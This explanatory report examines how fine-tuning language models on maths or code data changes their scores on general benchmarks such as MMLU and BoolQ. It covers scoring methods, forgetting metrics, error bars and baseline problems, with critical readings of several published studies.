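# Fine-tuning language models on maths or code: effects on MMLU, BoolQ and other general benchmarks

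## Narrow fine-tuning, MMLU and BoolQ

Narrow fine-tuning means further training a language model on one family of tasks, most often mathematics or programming. The model usually gets better at those tasks, but its scores on unrelated tests may stay the same, rise or fall, sometimes by a very large amount. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a freely downloadable model with 8 billion parameters, for one pass over a set of maths problems. Its accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions about short passages, dropped from 84% to 9%. When they instead trained it for one pass over a set of programming tasks, its accuracy was 85%.

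Almost all the evidence comes from open-weight models, few of which have more than 32 billion parameters. It is unclear how well the findings apply to the strongest commercial systems.

### Training a model, then training it again

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). These probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. At each point in the text, the model predicts the next token, and the training procedure shifts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable.

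This stage produces a base model, which can only continue text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B completed it with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, an instruction-tuned model of the same size, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow requests. Its input follows a fixed layout, called the chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. An instruction-tuned model has far more answering habits than a base model, and later training can disturb them.

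Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the most common way to specialise either kind. The training set consists of pairs, a question *q* and a written-out answer *r*, and training looks for weights θ that make the given answers as probable as possible. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *MetaMath*, write the quantity to maximise as

L(θ) = Σ log P(*r* | *q*; θ)

with the sum running over all the pairs. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it. So every token of the answer counts, the stock phrases as much as the arithmetic. The tokens of the question normally do not count, because the model has to learn to answer questions and has no need to predict them.

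Nothing in that sum concerns history, law or reading comprehension. Yet the maths examples change the same weights that the model uses for history and law, and those weights stay near their old values mainly because each step is small. The learning rate, which sets the step size, is typically ten to a hundred times smaller in SFT than in pretraining, according to Lambert. OLMo 2, a fully open model, had a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT.

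Continued pretraining goes back to predicting the next token in raw text, but the text comes from one field. There are no question-and-answer pairs unless the documents happen to contain them, every token contributes to the training loss, and the datasets are much larger. To make Minerva, the best-known maths example, Google further trained PaLM, a general model, on billions of tokens from scientific papers and mathematical web pages.

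Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own answers. In the form developers use for maths and code, the model writes several attempts at a problem and a program checks each one, by comparing the final number with the known result or by running the code. Training then makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable and, in most versions, those of failed attempts less probable. Nobody has to write a solution for the model to copy. Lambert calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to distinguish it from the older reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, trained on people's preferences, supplies the reward.

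LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, limits which numbers training changes, and it can be combined with any of these methods. Full fine-tuning changes every entry of each large weight matrix W in a model. LoRA freezes W, learns two thin matrices, B and A, and uses W + BA as the effective weights. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries; with thin matrices 16 numbers wide, LoRA trains about 131,000, under 1% as many. This saves memory, but it also restricts the kinds of change that training can make. Yu and colleagues fully fine-tuned their 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, but because of the cost they used QLoRA, which applies LoRA on top of a compressed copy of the weights, for the 70-billion one. Comparisons between model sizes are often flawed in this way, because the training method changes along with the size.

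### Three common training sets

MetaMathQA contains 395,000 maths questions with worked answers. Yu and colleagues built it from the training problems of two existing benchmarks, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (high-school competition problems). They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write new solutions to these questions, reword the questions, and solve versions with one number hidden, and they kept only solutions that reached the right result. In one item, James buys 5 packs of beef, each weighing 4 pounds, at $5.50 a pound, and the question is what he paid. The answer multiplies 5 by 4 to get 20 pounds, multiplies 20 by 5.5 to get $110, and ends with "The answer is: 110". In a backward version, the number of packs is *x*, the total is $110, and the task is to find *x*.

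The gains on the task itself are large. This training raised LLaMA-2 7B's score on GSM8K from 14.6% to 66.5%. But the model also learns the answer format. NuminaMath, another popular maths set, puts the final result in a LaTeX box instead of after a closing phrase, and Lambert notes that training on both sets can give worse performance than training on just one.

The usual code set is Magicoder-Evol-Instruct, which has about 110,000 programming requests and their solutions. In Evol-Instruct, a language model rewrites a simple programming task into a harder one, for example by adding a constraint or asking for a faster method. *Magicoder* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used the set alongside 75,000 tasks of its own, which a model had written from snippets of open-source code. A typical request might ask for a Python function that finds the longest run of equal numbers in a list while reading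 the list only once. The answer would give the function and perhaps a few lines on how it works.

In *OpenWebMath*, Paster, Dos Santos and colleagues (2023) filtered Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 200 billion web documents, to make a dataset for continued pretraining. It contains 14.7 billion tokens of mathematical pages, mostly from question-and-answer forums, and they took care to preserve the equations. MetaMathQA is probably more than a hundred times smaller, if its items average a couple of hundred tokens. Paster and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on OpenWebMath and compared it with a model of the same size trained on 300 billion tokens of general text. The OpenWebMath model scored higher on easy algebra problems (5.6% against 3.9%) but lower on simple arithmetic word problems (16.7% against 21.8%).

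### What MMLU and BoolQ measure

MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), is an exam of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to US history, law and medicine. Students collected the questions from practice exams and other free material online. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The test set has 14,079 questions, with at least 100 in every subject. Another five per subject serve as solved examples that a tester can show the model first (few-shot prompting).

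One MMLU question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, …, 100, with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer is 76. In another, a salesman ignores a no-trespassing sign, drives up to a house and is injured by an explosive charge under the driveway, and the model must choose the correct ruling on damages. Crowd workers without special training answered 34.5% of the questions correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 90% in their own fields.

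Several MMLU subjects are in mathematics or computer science, so fine-tuning on maths or code can raise a model's average score without improving its scores in law or history. Scores by subject, where researchers publish them, are more informative than the average.

BoolQ is a narrower test, which Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) built from about 16,000 yes/no questions that people had typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia paragraph that contains the answer. One question asks whether the San Jose Sharks, an ice-hockey team, have won a Stanley Cup. The passage mentions that the team reached the finals once and lost in 2016, so the answer is no. The questions average about nine tokens and the passages 108. Because the passage supplies the facts, BoolQ depends more on reading than on stored knowledge. Fewer than 40% of the questions can be answered just by spotting a paraphrase.

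About 62% of BoolQ answers are "yes", so a model that always says "yes" scores about 62%, which is a better baseline than 50%. The practical maximum is also uncertain. When three of the BoolQ authors carefully relabelled 110 questions, the original annotations agreed with them 90% of the time, and about half of the disagreements were over ambiguous or debatable questions. A model that scores 84% is not far below that 90% agreement rate.

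Other benchmarks turn up repeatedly in the same studies:

- GSM8K consists of school maths word problems that take two to eight steps, 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. It measures the skill that maths fine-tuning aims at.
- BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) has 23 reasoning and language tasks on which earlier models had not beaten people, as *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models* (2025) describes it. Eight of them allow only two answers, according to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), so guessing already earns a fair score.
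- TriviaQA draws on 95,000 question-answer pairs by trivia enthusiasts, which Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, assembled; studies of fine-tuning use it as a test of world knowledge.
- HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a scene from four candidates. In an item that *Enhancing Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models* (2024) reproduces, the scene is a man on a water ski.
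- WinoGrande asks the model to fill a blank in a sentence with one of two candidates. People get 94% right, by the figure in *WinoWhat* (2025).
- ARC (AI2 Reasoning Challenge) consists of multiple-choice school science questions, in an Easy set and a harder Challenge set.

A model's general score is its accuracy on benchmarks unrelated to its fine-tuning task. Researchers call a drop in this score "forgetting" and a rise "positive transfer".

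### Two ways to read off an answer

All of these scores come from a harness, the software that builds the prompts, runs the model and marks its answers. In likelihood scoring, the harness compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the permitted answers. Hendrycks and colleagues scored MMLU this way, ending the prompt with "Answer:" and taking whichever of A, B, C and D had the highest probability as the model's choice. In generation scoring, the model writes a reply and a rule searches the text for the answer, for example by looking for a letter in brackets or for the words after a set phrase.

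Likelihood scoring always yields one of the permitted answers, but it doesn't let the model work through a problem first. Generation scoring is closer to how people use models, but it counts a correct answer as wrong if the rule for extracting answers misses it. Lambert writes that some changes of prompt format can take a model's score from 60% to nearly zero. He adds that likelihood scoring is more common for models fresh from pretraining, while generation scoring is standard for models with further training. On BoolQ, a model that always picked "no" would get about 38% with likelihood scoring. With generation scoring, a model that writes neither "yes" nor "no" can score close to zero, so this method is the likelier source of a figure like 9%.

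### Who relies on these scores

People who build specialist models need to know whether fine-tuning has weakened the model's general abilities. A maths tutor still has to understand a pupil's question, read a passage and know some facts about the world. A developer who tests only on GSM8K will see the improvement in maths but miss changes in these other abilities. If scores on general benchmarks have fallen, the remedy depends on the cause. Lost knowledge calls for different training, while a change in how the model answers may need only a different prompt.

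Papers and release notes sometimes cite a change of less than a point on a benchmark such as MMLU as evidence that fine-tuning left a model's general ability intact. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because gains in the maths subjects can cancel losses elsewhere, and multiple-choice questions may miss changes in how the model reads or writes. A large fall is also ambiguous, because the model may only have changed how it formats its answers.

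MMLU can still detect damage from narrow fine-tuning, although it no longer separates the best models well. By mid-2024 the leading models scored about 88%, close to the estimate for human experts, and a hand check of 5,700 questions that year suggested that about 6.5% of the whole exam contains errors, so top scores have little room to rise. The three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that Zheng and colleagues used started between 66% and 74%, so their scores could fall a long way before reaching the 25% expected from guessing.

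## How a change in score is counted, and against which baseline

Most studies of narrow fine-tuning report one number per benchmark, the average score after training minus the average before. If a model answers 70 of 100 exam questions correctly both times, that number is zero, even if the model lost ten correct answers in history and gained ten in algebra. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, object to this method because knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another.

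They compare the answers question by question. For a test of N questions they define

F = (questions right before training and wrong after) / N

BT = (questions wrong before training and right after) / N

F measures forgetting. BT (backward transfer) is an older term for the effect of new training on earlier abilities, but here it covers only the gains. The ordinary change in average score equals BT − F, so it is zero whether F and BT are both 1% or both 20%.

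The average score can barely change even when many answers flip. Harmon and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found an F of 10.8% and a BT of 11.4% across their benchmarks, after a deduction for lucky guesses. More than a fifth of the answers flipped, but the average moved by only about half a point. They acknowledge that a flip from right to wrong does not prove that the model lost the fact, since it may still hold the fact but no longer produce it under that test's prompt.

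### Allowing for lucky guesses

Some flips on a multiple-choice test are due to luck, because a model can guess right one time and wrong the next without any loss of ability. To estimate how many, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either always answers a question correctly or picks among its *k* options with equal probability.

Call the model's accuracy *a* and the share of questions it gets right by luck *x*. The questions it guessed at are the lucky ones plus all the wrong ones, or *x* + (1 − *a*). A guess fails (*k* − 1) times out of *k*, so

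(1 − *a*) / (*x* + 1 − *a*) = (*k* − 1) / *k*

which gives *x* = (1 − *a*) / (*k* − 1). A model that scores 80% with four options gets 20% wrong, so the formula puts 6.7% down to luck and leaves 73.3% that the model knew.

A chance flip from right to wrong needs a lucky answer before training and a wrong one after. Treating these as independent events, the authors multiply the two shares:

F_chance = (1 − *a*_before) / (*k* − 1) × (1 − *a*_after)

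They subtract this from F, replace any negative result with zero, and call the result F_true. The chance term for BT is the same expression, so the correction lowers F and BT by the same amount and their difference doesn't change, unless one of them reaches zero.

If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and no question improves, F is 10%. The chance term is 6.7% × 30% = 2%, so the corrected loss is 8 points. Harmon and colleagues use this example but give the corrected figure as about 6%, which does not follow from their formula. The example is also slightly inconsistent with the guessing model, under which about 2% of the questions should have flipped from wrong to right by luck. If they had, F would have been 12% and the corrected loss 10 points, the same as the fall in the average.

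The formula also limits F_true to the share of questions the model could answer without guessing before training, (*k* × *a*_before − 1) / (*k* − 1), or 73.3% in the example. The ceiling for BT is the same expression with the accuracy after training. Ceilings matter when two scores start from different levels. Instruction tuning made Qwen2.5 3B, a small model from Alibaba, lose 10.9 points in logic and 11.7 in a group of questions on sport and films. The ceilings were 36.2 and 55.8, so these similar losses were 30% and 21% of the largest possible.

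The correction is probably too small, even on its own assumptions. It multiplies the share of lucky answers by the error rate on the whole test, but the model is especially likely to miss a question it guessed at before. Suppose an unchanged model scores 70% on four-option questions and guesses afresh on every run. It guesses at 40% of the questions and gets a quarter of those right, which is 10% of the test. On the second run it misses three quarters of that 10%, so F is 7.5%. The formula subtracts 10% × 30% = 3%, so the remaining 4.5 points are wrongly counted as forgetting.

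Real models are steadier than this, because they often repeat the same wrong answer. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained further with reinforcement learning, gives a rough idea of the noise, because Harmon and colleagues suspect that the training barely changed it. They found an F_true of 1.3% and a BT_true of 1.4%. They had the models write out their answers at a temperature of 0.6, which leaves some randomness in the choice of each word, so a few flips are expected. Running the unchanged model twice and counting the flips would measure the noise more directly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, on two samples from the same model, before it compares different models.

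### Why the correction breaks on BoolQ

BoolQ has two options, so the formula assumes one lucky right answer for every wrong one, and *x* = 1 − *a*. The model that Zheng and colleagues trained on maths started at 84%, which gives 16% lucky answers and 68% known. After training it scored 9%, which gives 91% lucky answers and −82% known. Both results are impossible, since the model can't have more lucky right answers than right answers or know a negative share of the material.

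The chance term is 16% × 91% = 14.6%. Raw forgetting must lie between 75%, if no question improved, and 84%, if the model lost every correct answer it had. Corrected forgetting is therefore between 60% and 69%. The upper end exceeds the ceiling of 68%, which breaks the rule that a model cannot forget more than it knew. A model that picks evenly between "yes" and "no" scores about 50%, so a score of 9% needs some other explanation, such as replies that the harness cannot read. A correction for guessing does not account for those.

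The assumption that a model guesses evenly between the answers fails too. A model that always answers "yes" scores about 62% on BoolQ, and the formula counts 24% of the answers as known. If fine-tuning turns it into a model that always answers "no", it scores 38%. Forgetting (F) is then 62%, backward transfer (BT) is 38%, and the chance term is 38% × 62% = 23.6%. The corrected figures are 38% forgetting and 14% backward transfer, even though the model's answers don't depend on the question before or after fine-tuning. A simple safeguard is to score the "yes" and "no" questions separately and average the two results, which gives both models 50%.

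MMLU has a milder version of the problem. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) counts 3,776 test questions whose correct answer is D and only 3,222 whose correct answer is A. The imbalance makes little difference over the whole exam, where a model that always picked D would score 27%, but the same model would score 47% in high-school statistics and 11% in human ageing. Models do favour particular letters. In the same paper, the standard deviation of Llama-2-7B-chat's accuracy across positions of the correct option was 16 points, against 4 for phi-2, a small model from Microsoft. If fine-tuning changes a model's preference for certain letters, its score in a subject can change even if its ability in that subject has not.

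### How big a change has to be

A benchmark contains a limited number of questions, and a different set of equally good questions would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of a score *a* on *n* questions is

SE = √(*a*(1 − *a*) / *n*)

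and a 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. For a difference between two models whose averages are all that is known, the standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors.

If the results for each question are available, a paired comparison is usually more precise. Two versions of one model find mostly the same questions hard, so much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels. Miller recommends computing the standard error from the question-by-question differences. With right-or-wrong scoring, the quantities needed are just the uncorrected F and BT:

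SE_paired = √((F + BT − (BT − F)²) / *n*)

The table applies these formulas to the tests most relevant to this report. The paired column assumes 8% of answers flipped from right to wrong and 7% from wrong to right. *When Benchmarks are Targets* counts 14,042 questions in its copy of MMLU, slightly fewer than in the original.

| Test and starting score | Questions | One score | Difference of two averages | Paired difference |
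|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, 84% | about 3,200 | ±1.3 points | ±1.8 | ±1.3 |
| MMLU, 70% | 14,042 | ±0.8 | ±1.1 | ±0.6 |
| Maths and computing subjects of MMLU, 70% | 1,476 | ±2.3 | ±3.3 | ±2.0 |
| One MMLU subject of 100 questions, 70% | 100 | ±9.0 | ±12.7 | ±7.6 |

The fall from 84% to 9% on BoolQ is about forty times the margin of error for comparing two averages. In the same study, the rise from 84% to 85% after code training is within that margin, so it is not evidence of a change in either direction. Harmon and colleagues quote MMLU losses of about 2% and about 10% from earlier studies of post-training, and both are too large to be sampling error on the full exam.

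Smaller changes are harder to interpret. In *The WoW*, Sun, Duan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on problems drawn from textbooks, technical articles and other educational material. The scores of their 4- and 8-billion-parameter models changed by at most 0.7 points on MMLU and three other exams. On MMLU, a 0.7-point change is within the margin of error for comparing two averages and close to the margin for a paired comparison. Their 3-billion-parameter model lost between 1.1 and 2.6 points. On MMLU, a 1.1-point loss would be borderline and a 2.6-point loss would be real.

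These margins are minimums because they cover the choice of questions and any randomness in the answers, but not the randomness of training. Fine-tuning twice on the same data in a different order produces two different models, and a study with one run per condition cannot measure how much their scores would differ. Related questions widen the margins further. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one that treats the questions as independent. BoolQ mostly avoids this problem because each question comes with its own passage.

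*evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evaluations, notes that the field has largely reported scores without error bars, and that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Published error bars can also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines understate standard errors by 40 to 60%.

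The number of comparisons also matters. A study that tests five models on four benchmarks makes 20 comparisons, and on average one of them will fall outside a 95% margin by luck. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compares six models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and concludes that claims about how models rank need both pairing by question and a correction for the number of comparisons.

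### When the starting score is too low

A precisely measured change in score is still misleading if the baseline score is wrong. Base models often score poorly for reasons that have little to do with what they know. For example, a base model given a four-option question may write another question or discuss the options instead of answering. Almost any training that teaches it to give an answer and stop will then raise its score, and a researcher who used maths data may mistakenly conclude that maths improved the model's general reasoning.

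Harmon and colleagues found that instruction tuning gave Qwen2.5 7B a backward transfer (BT) of 19.0% in maths and a forgetting score (F) of 4.2%. They think such gains mostly reflect better access to knowledge that the base model already had. To make the comparison fair, they showed base models solved examples of the answer format before each question. When they removed these examples and gave base models the same prompts as instruction-tuned ones, the models that Alibaba had pretrained further on code appeared to forget far more, largely because they wrapped their answers in code where the harness could not find them. The same problem affects ratios such as the Transferability Index, which compares a model's gains outside maths with its gains in maths.

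In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) divided 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, into those trained before and after November 2023. Around then, developers began to describe practices such as mixing instructions and question-answer pairs into pretraining data. They estimated each model's training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, then fitted a curve that predicts a model's score from its compute, with one extra term for whether the model was new. For the same compute, newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a school maths test.

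Next they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths examples, including MetaMathQA, for GSM8K. After three passes over the data, the gap between newer and older models was about half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models had gained the most, and some had started at the level of random guessing.

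Their explanation is that the newer models had already practised the kind of task in the test, even if they had never seen its questions. Two further experiments support it. In the first, they took only older models and fine-tuned copies of the larger ones for one pass on the same task data. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, close to the gap between new and old models. After they fine-tuned both groups, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each test.

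The second experiment kept the same models and changed the test format. ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing how a scene continues) normally use a cloze format, in which the harness compares the probabilities the model gives to each full answer and never shows the list of options. In that format, new and old models differed by 0.1 points on ARC and 1.2 on HellaSwag. With the options listed as A to D, as in MMLU, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. When MMLU was put into the cloze format, the newer models' lead shrank from 6.8 points to 0.8. So a large part of an MMLU score measures skill at multiple-choice tests, and a model can gain or lose that skill without any change in its knowledge of the subjects tested.

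The result is weaker on other benchmarks. The newer models' lead fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest MATH problems, and both leads remained statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that their training data did not match these tests well enough. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while most of their training questions had four. When they cut MMLU-Pro questions to four options, the lead fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. The problem also appears in instruction-tuned models. Among 36 instruction and chat models, newer ones led by 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K before the shared fine-tuning, and by 0.1 and 2.7 after it.

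For Qwen 2 and four other models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, benchmark accuracy got worse after fine-tuning at the usual learning rate, so the study used a rate ten times lower. That is reasonable for comparing models at their best, which was the study's purpose. But because the training was adjusted until it stopped doing harm, the results understate how much forgetting fine-tuning with standard settings can cause.

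### Matched controls

A researcher can replace a bad baseline with a matched control by training one copy of a model on maths and another on neutral data, then comparing the two. The two runs should otherwise match in number of training tokens, learning rate, prompt layout and, as far as possible, the length and form of the answers.

Suppose a base model scores 40% on MMLU, the maths-trained copy 50% and the control 55%. The maths-trained copy is 10 points above the base model but 5 points below the control. The control gained 15 points just from learning to answer questions, so the usual comparison, against the base model, gives the effect of the maths data the wrong sign.

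Truly neutral control data are hard to find. A control model trained on multiple-choice questions learns the test format directly, which makes the maths-tuned model look worse than it should. One trained on long, chatty replies may pick up a habit that lowers its score on tests with one-letter answers. A good compromise is to keep the form of the maths answers, with short worked steps and a final line stating the result, and change only the subject. Even then, the comparison shows only how the effect of maths data differs from that of similar data on other subjects.

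Outsiders usually cannot build a matched control for a specialist model that a company has released, because they lack the training data and the exact settings. They can still fine-tune both the specialist and its parent on the same multiple-choice questions before testing them, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did. If a gap in general knowledge remains, the answer format is an unlikely cause. If the gap disappears, the cause is less clear, because the extra training may have restored some knowledge as well as the ability to answer in the required format.

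### How much of MMLU is maths or computing

About 10.5% of MMLU's test questions cover what a maths or code model has practised, calculated from the subject counts in *When Benchmarks are Targets*. The five mathematics subjects, which run from elementary mathematics to abstract algebra and include high-school statistics, have 1,064 questions, or 7.6% of the total. Computer science at two levels, computer security and machine learning have another 412, or 2.9%.

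Which subjects count as maths or computing is a matter of judgement. Counting electrical engineering as computing would raise the computing share from 2.9% to 4.0%. Harmon and colleagues put formal logic and econometrics under maths, which would raise the combined share to 12.2%. Physics, chemistry and accounting questions also involve calculation, so maths training could help with some of those.

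Maths and computing questions make up about a tenth of MMLU, which is enough to hide a real loss elsewhere. If maths training raises the score on those 1,476 questions by 20 points, the MMLU average rises by 2.1 points. The score on everything else could then fall by 2.3 points, well outside the sampling error, and the average would be the same as before training. The result also depends on whether the harness averages over questions or over subjects. Averaging over subjects raises the weight of maths and computing to 16%, because they make up 9 of the 57 subjects. It lowers the weight of professional law, which has 1,534 questions, more than all the maths and computing subjects combined, but is only one subject.

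A study of narrow fine-tuning should publish separate MMLU scores for maths, computing and the remaining subjects. Single subjects are too small to use, since many have only 100 questions and a ten-point change in one can easily be chance. Groups of subjects work better, as long as the researcher chooses them in advance.

Harmon and colleagues publish a split by subject group for both specialist and general models, combining MMLU subjects with parts of eleven other benchmarks. For instance, after Alibaba's continued pretraining on maths, forgetting in Qwen2.5-Math 7B was 20.0% in the liberal arts and 7.5% in maths. Some of the groups are odd, however. Counting objects comes under knowledge, and the "culture" group consists of two tasks, one on sport and one on film recommendations. They also formed the groups so that the tests within each showed similar trends in forgetting and improvement.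 This makes each group look more uniform than grouping by subject alone would, and may somewhat exaggerate the contrasts between groups.

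## What maths data and code data do to general scores

Studies differ on whether maths or code data lowers general scores more. In the experiment that took Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 84% to 9% on BoolQ, one pass over maths problems was often harmful, while one pass over programming tasks was mostly harmless. In an earlier experiment on an older model, code data did more damage than maths data. Both experiments used MetaMathQA as the maths data and Magicoder-Evol-Instruct as the code data, so the difference must come from the starting models, the training settings or the tests.

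### One pass over each dataset

Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, which they label Mistral-8B. Each run trained for one epoch on one dataset, with a batch size of 128. They measured gains in maths with GSM8K and gains in code with HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems in which a solution counts only if it passes the supplied tests. For general ability, they averaged scores on five other benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the learning rate after each dataset's name.

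| Model and training | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU | BBH | TriviaQA | BoolQ | HellaSwag | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B**, no further training | 79.0 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 52.9 | 64.8 | 84.3 | 74.2 | 68.9 |
| Maths, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 73.9 | – | 54.3 | 9.1 | 28.9 | 8.8 | 12.2 | 22.7 |
| Maths, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 80.3 | – | 65.7 | 42.9 | 61.8 | 78.7 | 71.8 | 64.2 |
| Code, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | – | 60.4 | 65.3 | 58.6 | 63.4 | 85.5 | 70.6 | 68.7 |
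| Code, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | – | 62.2 | 68.1 | 66.5 | 64.9 | 85.1 | 72.8 | 71.5 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, no further training | 80.5 | 82.3 | 74.3 | 66.0 | 55.9 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 72.2 |
| Maths, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 79.3 | – | 73.7 | 69.0 | 56.8 | 80.6 | 82.7 | 72.6 |
| Code, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | – | 83.1 | 74.0 | 70.4 | 58.0 | 86.2 | 82.3 | 74.2 |
| **Ministral-8B**, no further training | 80.4 | 72.6 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 61.1 | 84.7 | 83.4 | 72.0 |
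| Maths, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 81.5 | – | 59.2 | 54.0 | 45.9 | 60.6 | 67.4 | 57.4 |
| Code, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | – | 75.8 | 64.2 | 68.8 | 60.2 | 86.3 | 83.7 | 72.6 |

The collapse in the second row came from a run that also failed at maths. Its GSM8K score fell by 5.1 points, more than the margin of error of about 3.2 points for comparing two scores on that test, and its score on the harder MATH problems stayed at 27%. The fall on BoolQ to 9% is therefore weak evidence of how much general scores usually drop when a model is trained to specialise in maths. Scores on BBH and HellaSwag also fell far below chance, so unreadable replies are a likely cause there, as on BoolQ. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter removed most of the loss, and keeping the model's bottom layer fixed removed a little more.

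At the lower rate, the effect of the maths data depended heavily on the model. The general average fell by 4.7 points for Llama and 14.6 for Ministral, but rose by 0.4 for Qwen. (The paper's text gives Llama's starting average as 66.89, a misprint for 68.89 that makes the loss look like 2.7 points.) Ministral gained only 1.1 points on GSM8K and 3.2 on MATH. All three models already solved about 80% of GSM8K before this training, so they had little to gain from more word problems.

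At the lower rate, code training raised the general average by 2.6 points for Llama, 2.0 for Qwen and 0.7 for Ministral. Zheng and colleagues conclude that code data enhances general ability, but most of the gain came from BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles. Llama's BBH score rose by 13.6 points, while the average of its other four scores fell by 0.2. Ministral's results have the same pattern. Only Qwen improved more widely, gaining one to three points on TriviaQA, BoolQ and HellaSwag. MMLU scores barely changed for Llama and Qwen but fell by 1.7 points for Ministral. At the higher rate, Llama's MMLU score fell by 2.9 points. Both falls are too large to be sampling error.

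Llama's low starting score may also partly explain its jump on BBH. Before code training, it was 12 to 13 points behind the other two models on BBH, though close to them on BoolQ and ahead on TriviaQA. After code training it scored 66.5% on BBH, about where the others started. The training may have corrected a problem with how Llama answered BBH prompts, which would raise the score without improving its reasoning.

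The code results table gives the wrong starting average for Ministral. It lists 73.75, but the model's five scores average 71.97, the figure in the maths table. With the correct baseline, code training raises Ministral's average by 0.7 points instead of lowering it by 1.1.

The two datasets also differ in size, and the study did not adjust for this. At a batch size of 128, one epoch takes about 3,100 weight updates on MetaMathQA and about 860 on the code set, so the maths runs made more than three times as many updates at the same learning rate. The code runs may also have taught the models little. HumanEval scores rose by between 0.8 and 3.3 points, well within the margin of error of around 10 points for comparing two scores on its 164 problems. Part of the reason code looks harmless could be that the models were trained on less of it.

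### When code did more harm

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B. They trained separate copies on each dataset for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 epochs, using either full fine-tuning or LoRA at rank 16, 64 or 256. The rank is the width of LoRA's thin matrices.

Their general score is the average of HellaSwag, WinoGrande and the ARC Challenge set, all with likelihood scoring. They show the model's average before fine-tuning only as a line in a chart, but it was probably near the 65% or so that the lightest LoRA runs scored. Random guessing would score about 33%. The table shows the general score after fine-tuning, in per cent.

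| Training | 1 epoch | 4 epochs | 16 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, full fine-tuning | 59.5 | 51.2 | 41.4 |
| Code, LoRA rank 256 | 65.5 | 63.1 | 51.7 |
| Code, LoRA rank 64 | 65.2 | 63.2 | 51.0 |
| Code, LoRA rank 16 | 65.3 | 65.2 | 60.9 |
| Maths, full fine-tuning | 59.8 | 59.0 | 55.9 |
| Maths, LoRA rank 256 | 61.3 | 59.9 | 56.7 |
| Maths, LoRA rank 64 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 56.8 |
| Maths, LoRA rank 16 | 62.8 | 61.6 | 59.6 |

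Under full fine-tuning, code and maths lowered the score equally in the first epoch, by about five or six points. After 16 epochs, the model trained on code had lost roughly three quarters of its margin over guessing, while the model trained on maths had lost about nine points.

Biderman and colleagues conclude that training on code causes more forgetting than training on maths, but their LoRA figures only partly support this. At every rank, the models trained on code kept a higher general score than the models trained on maths for the first four epochs, and at rank 16 they still did after 16 epochs. Code did cause more forgetting in full fine-tuning beyond the first epoch, and in higher-rank LoRA in very long runs.

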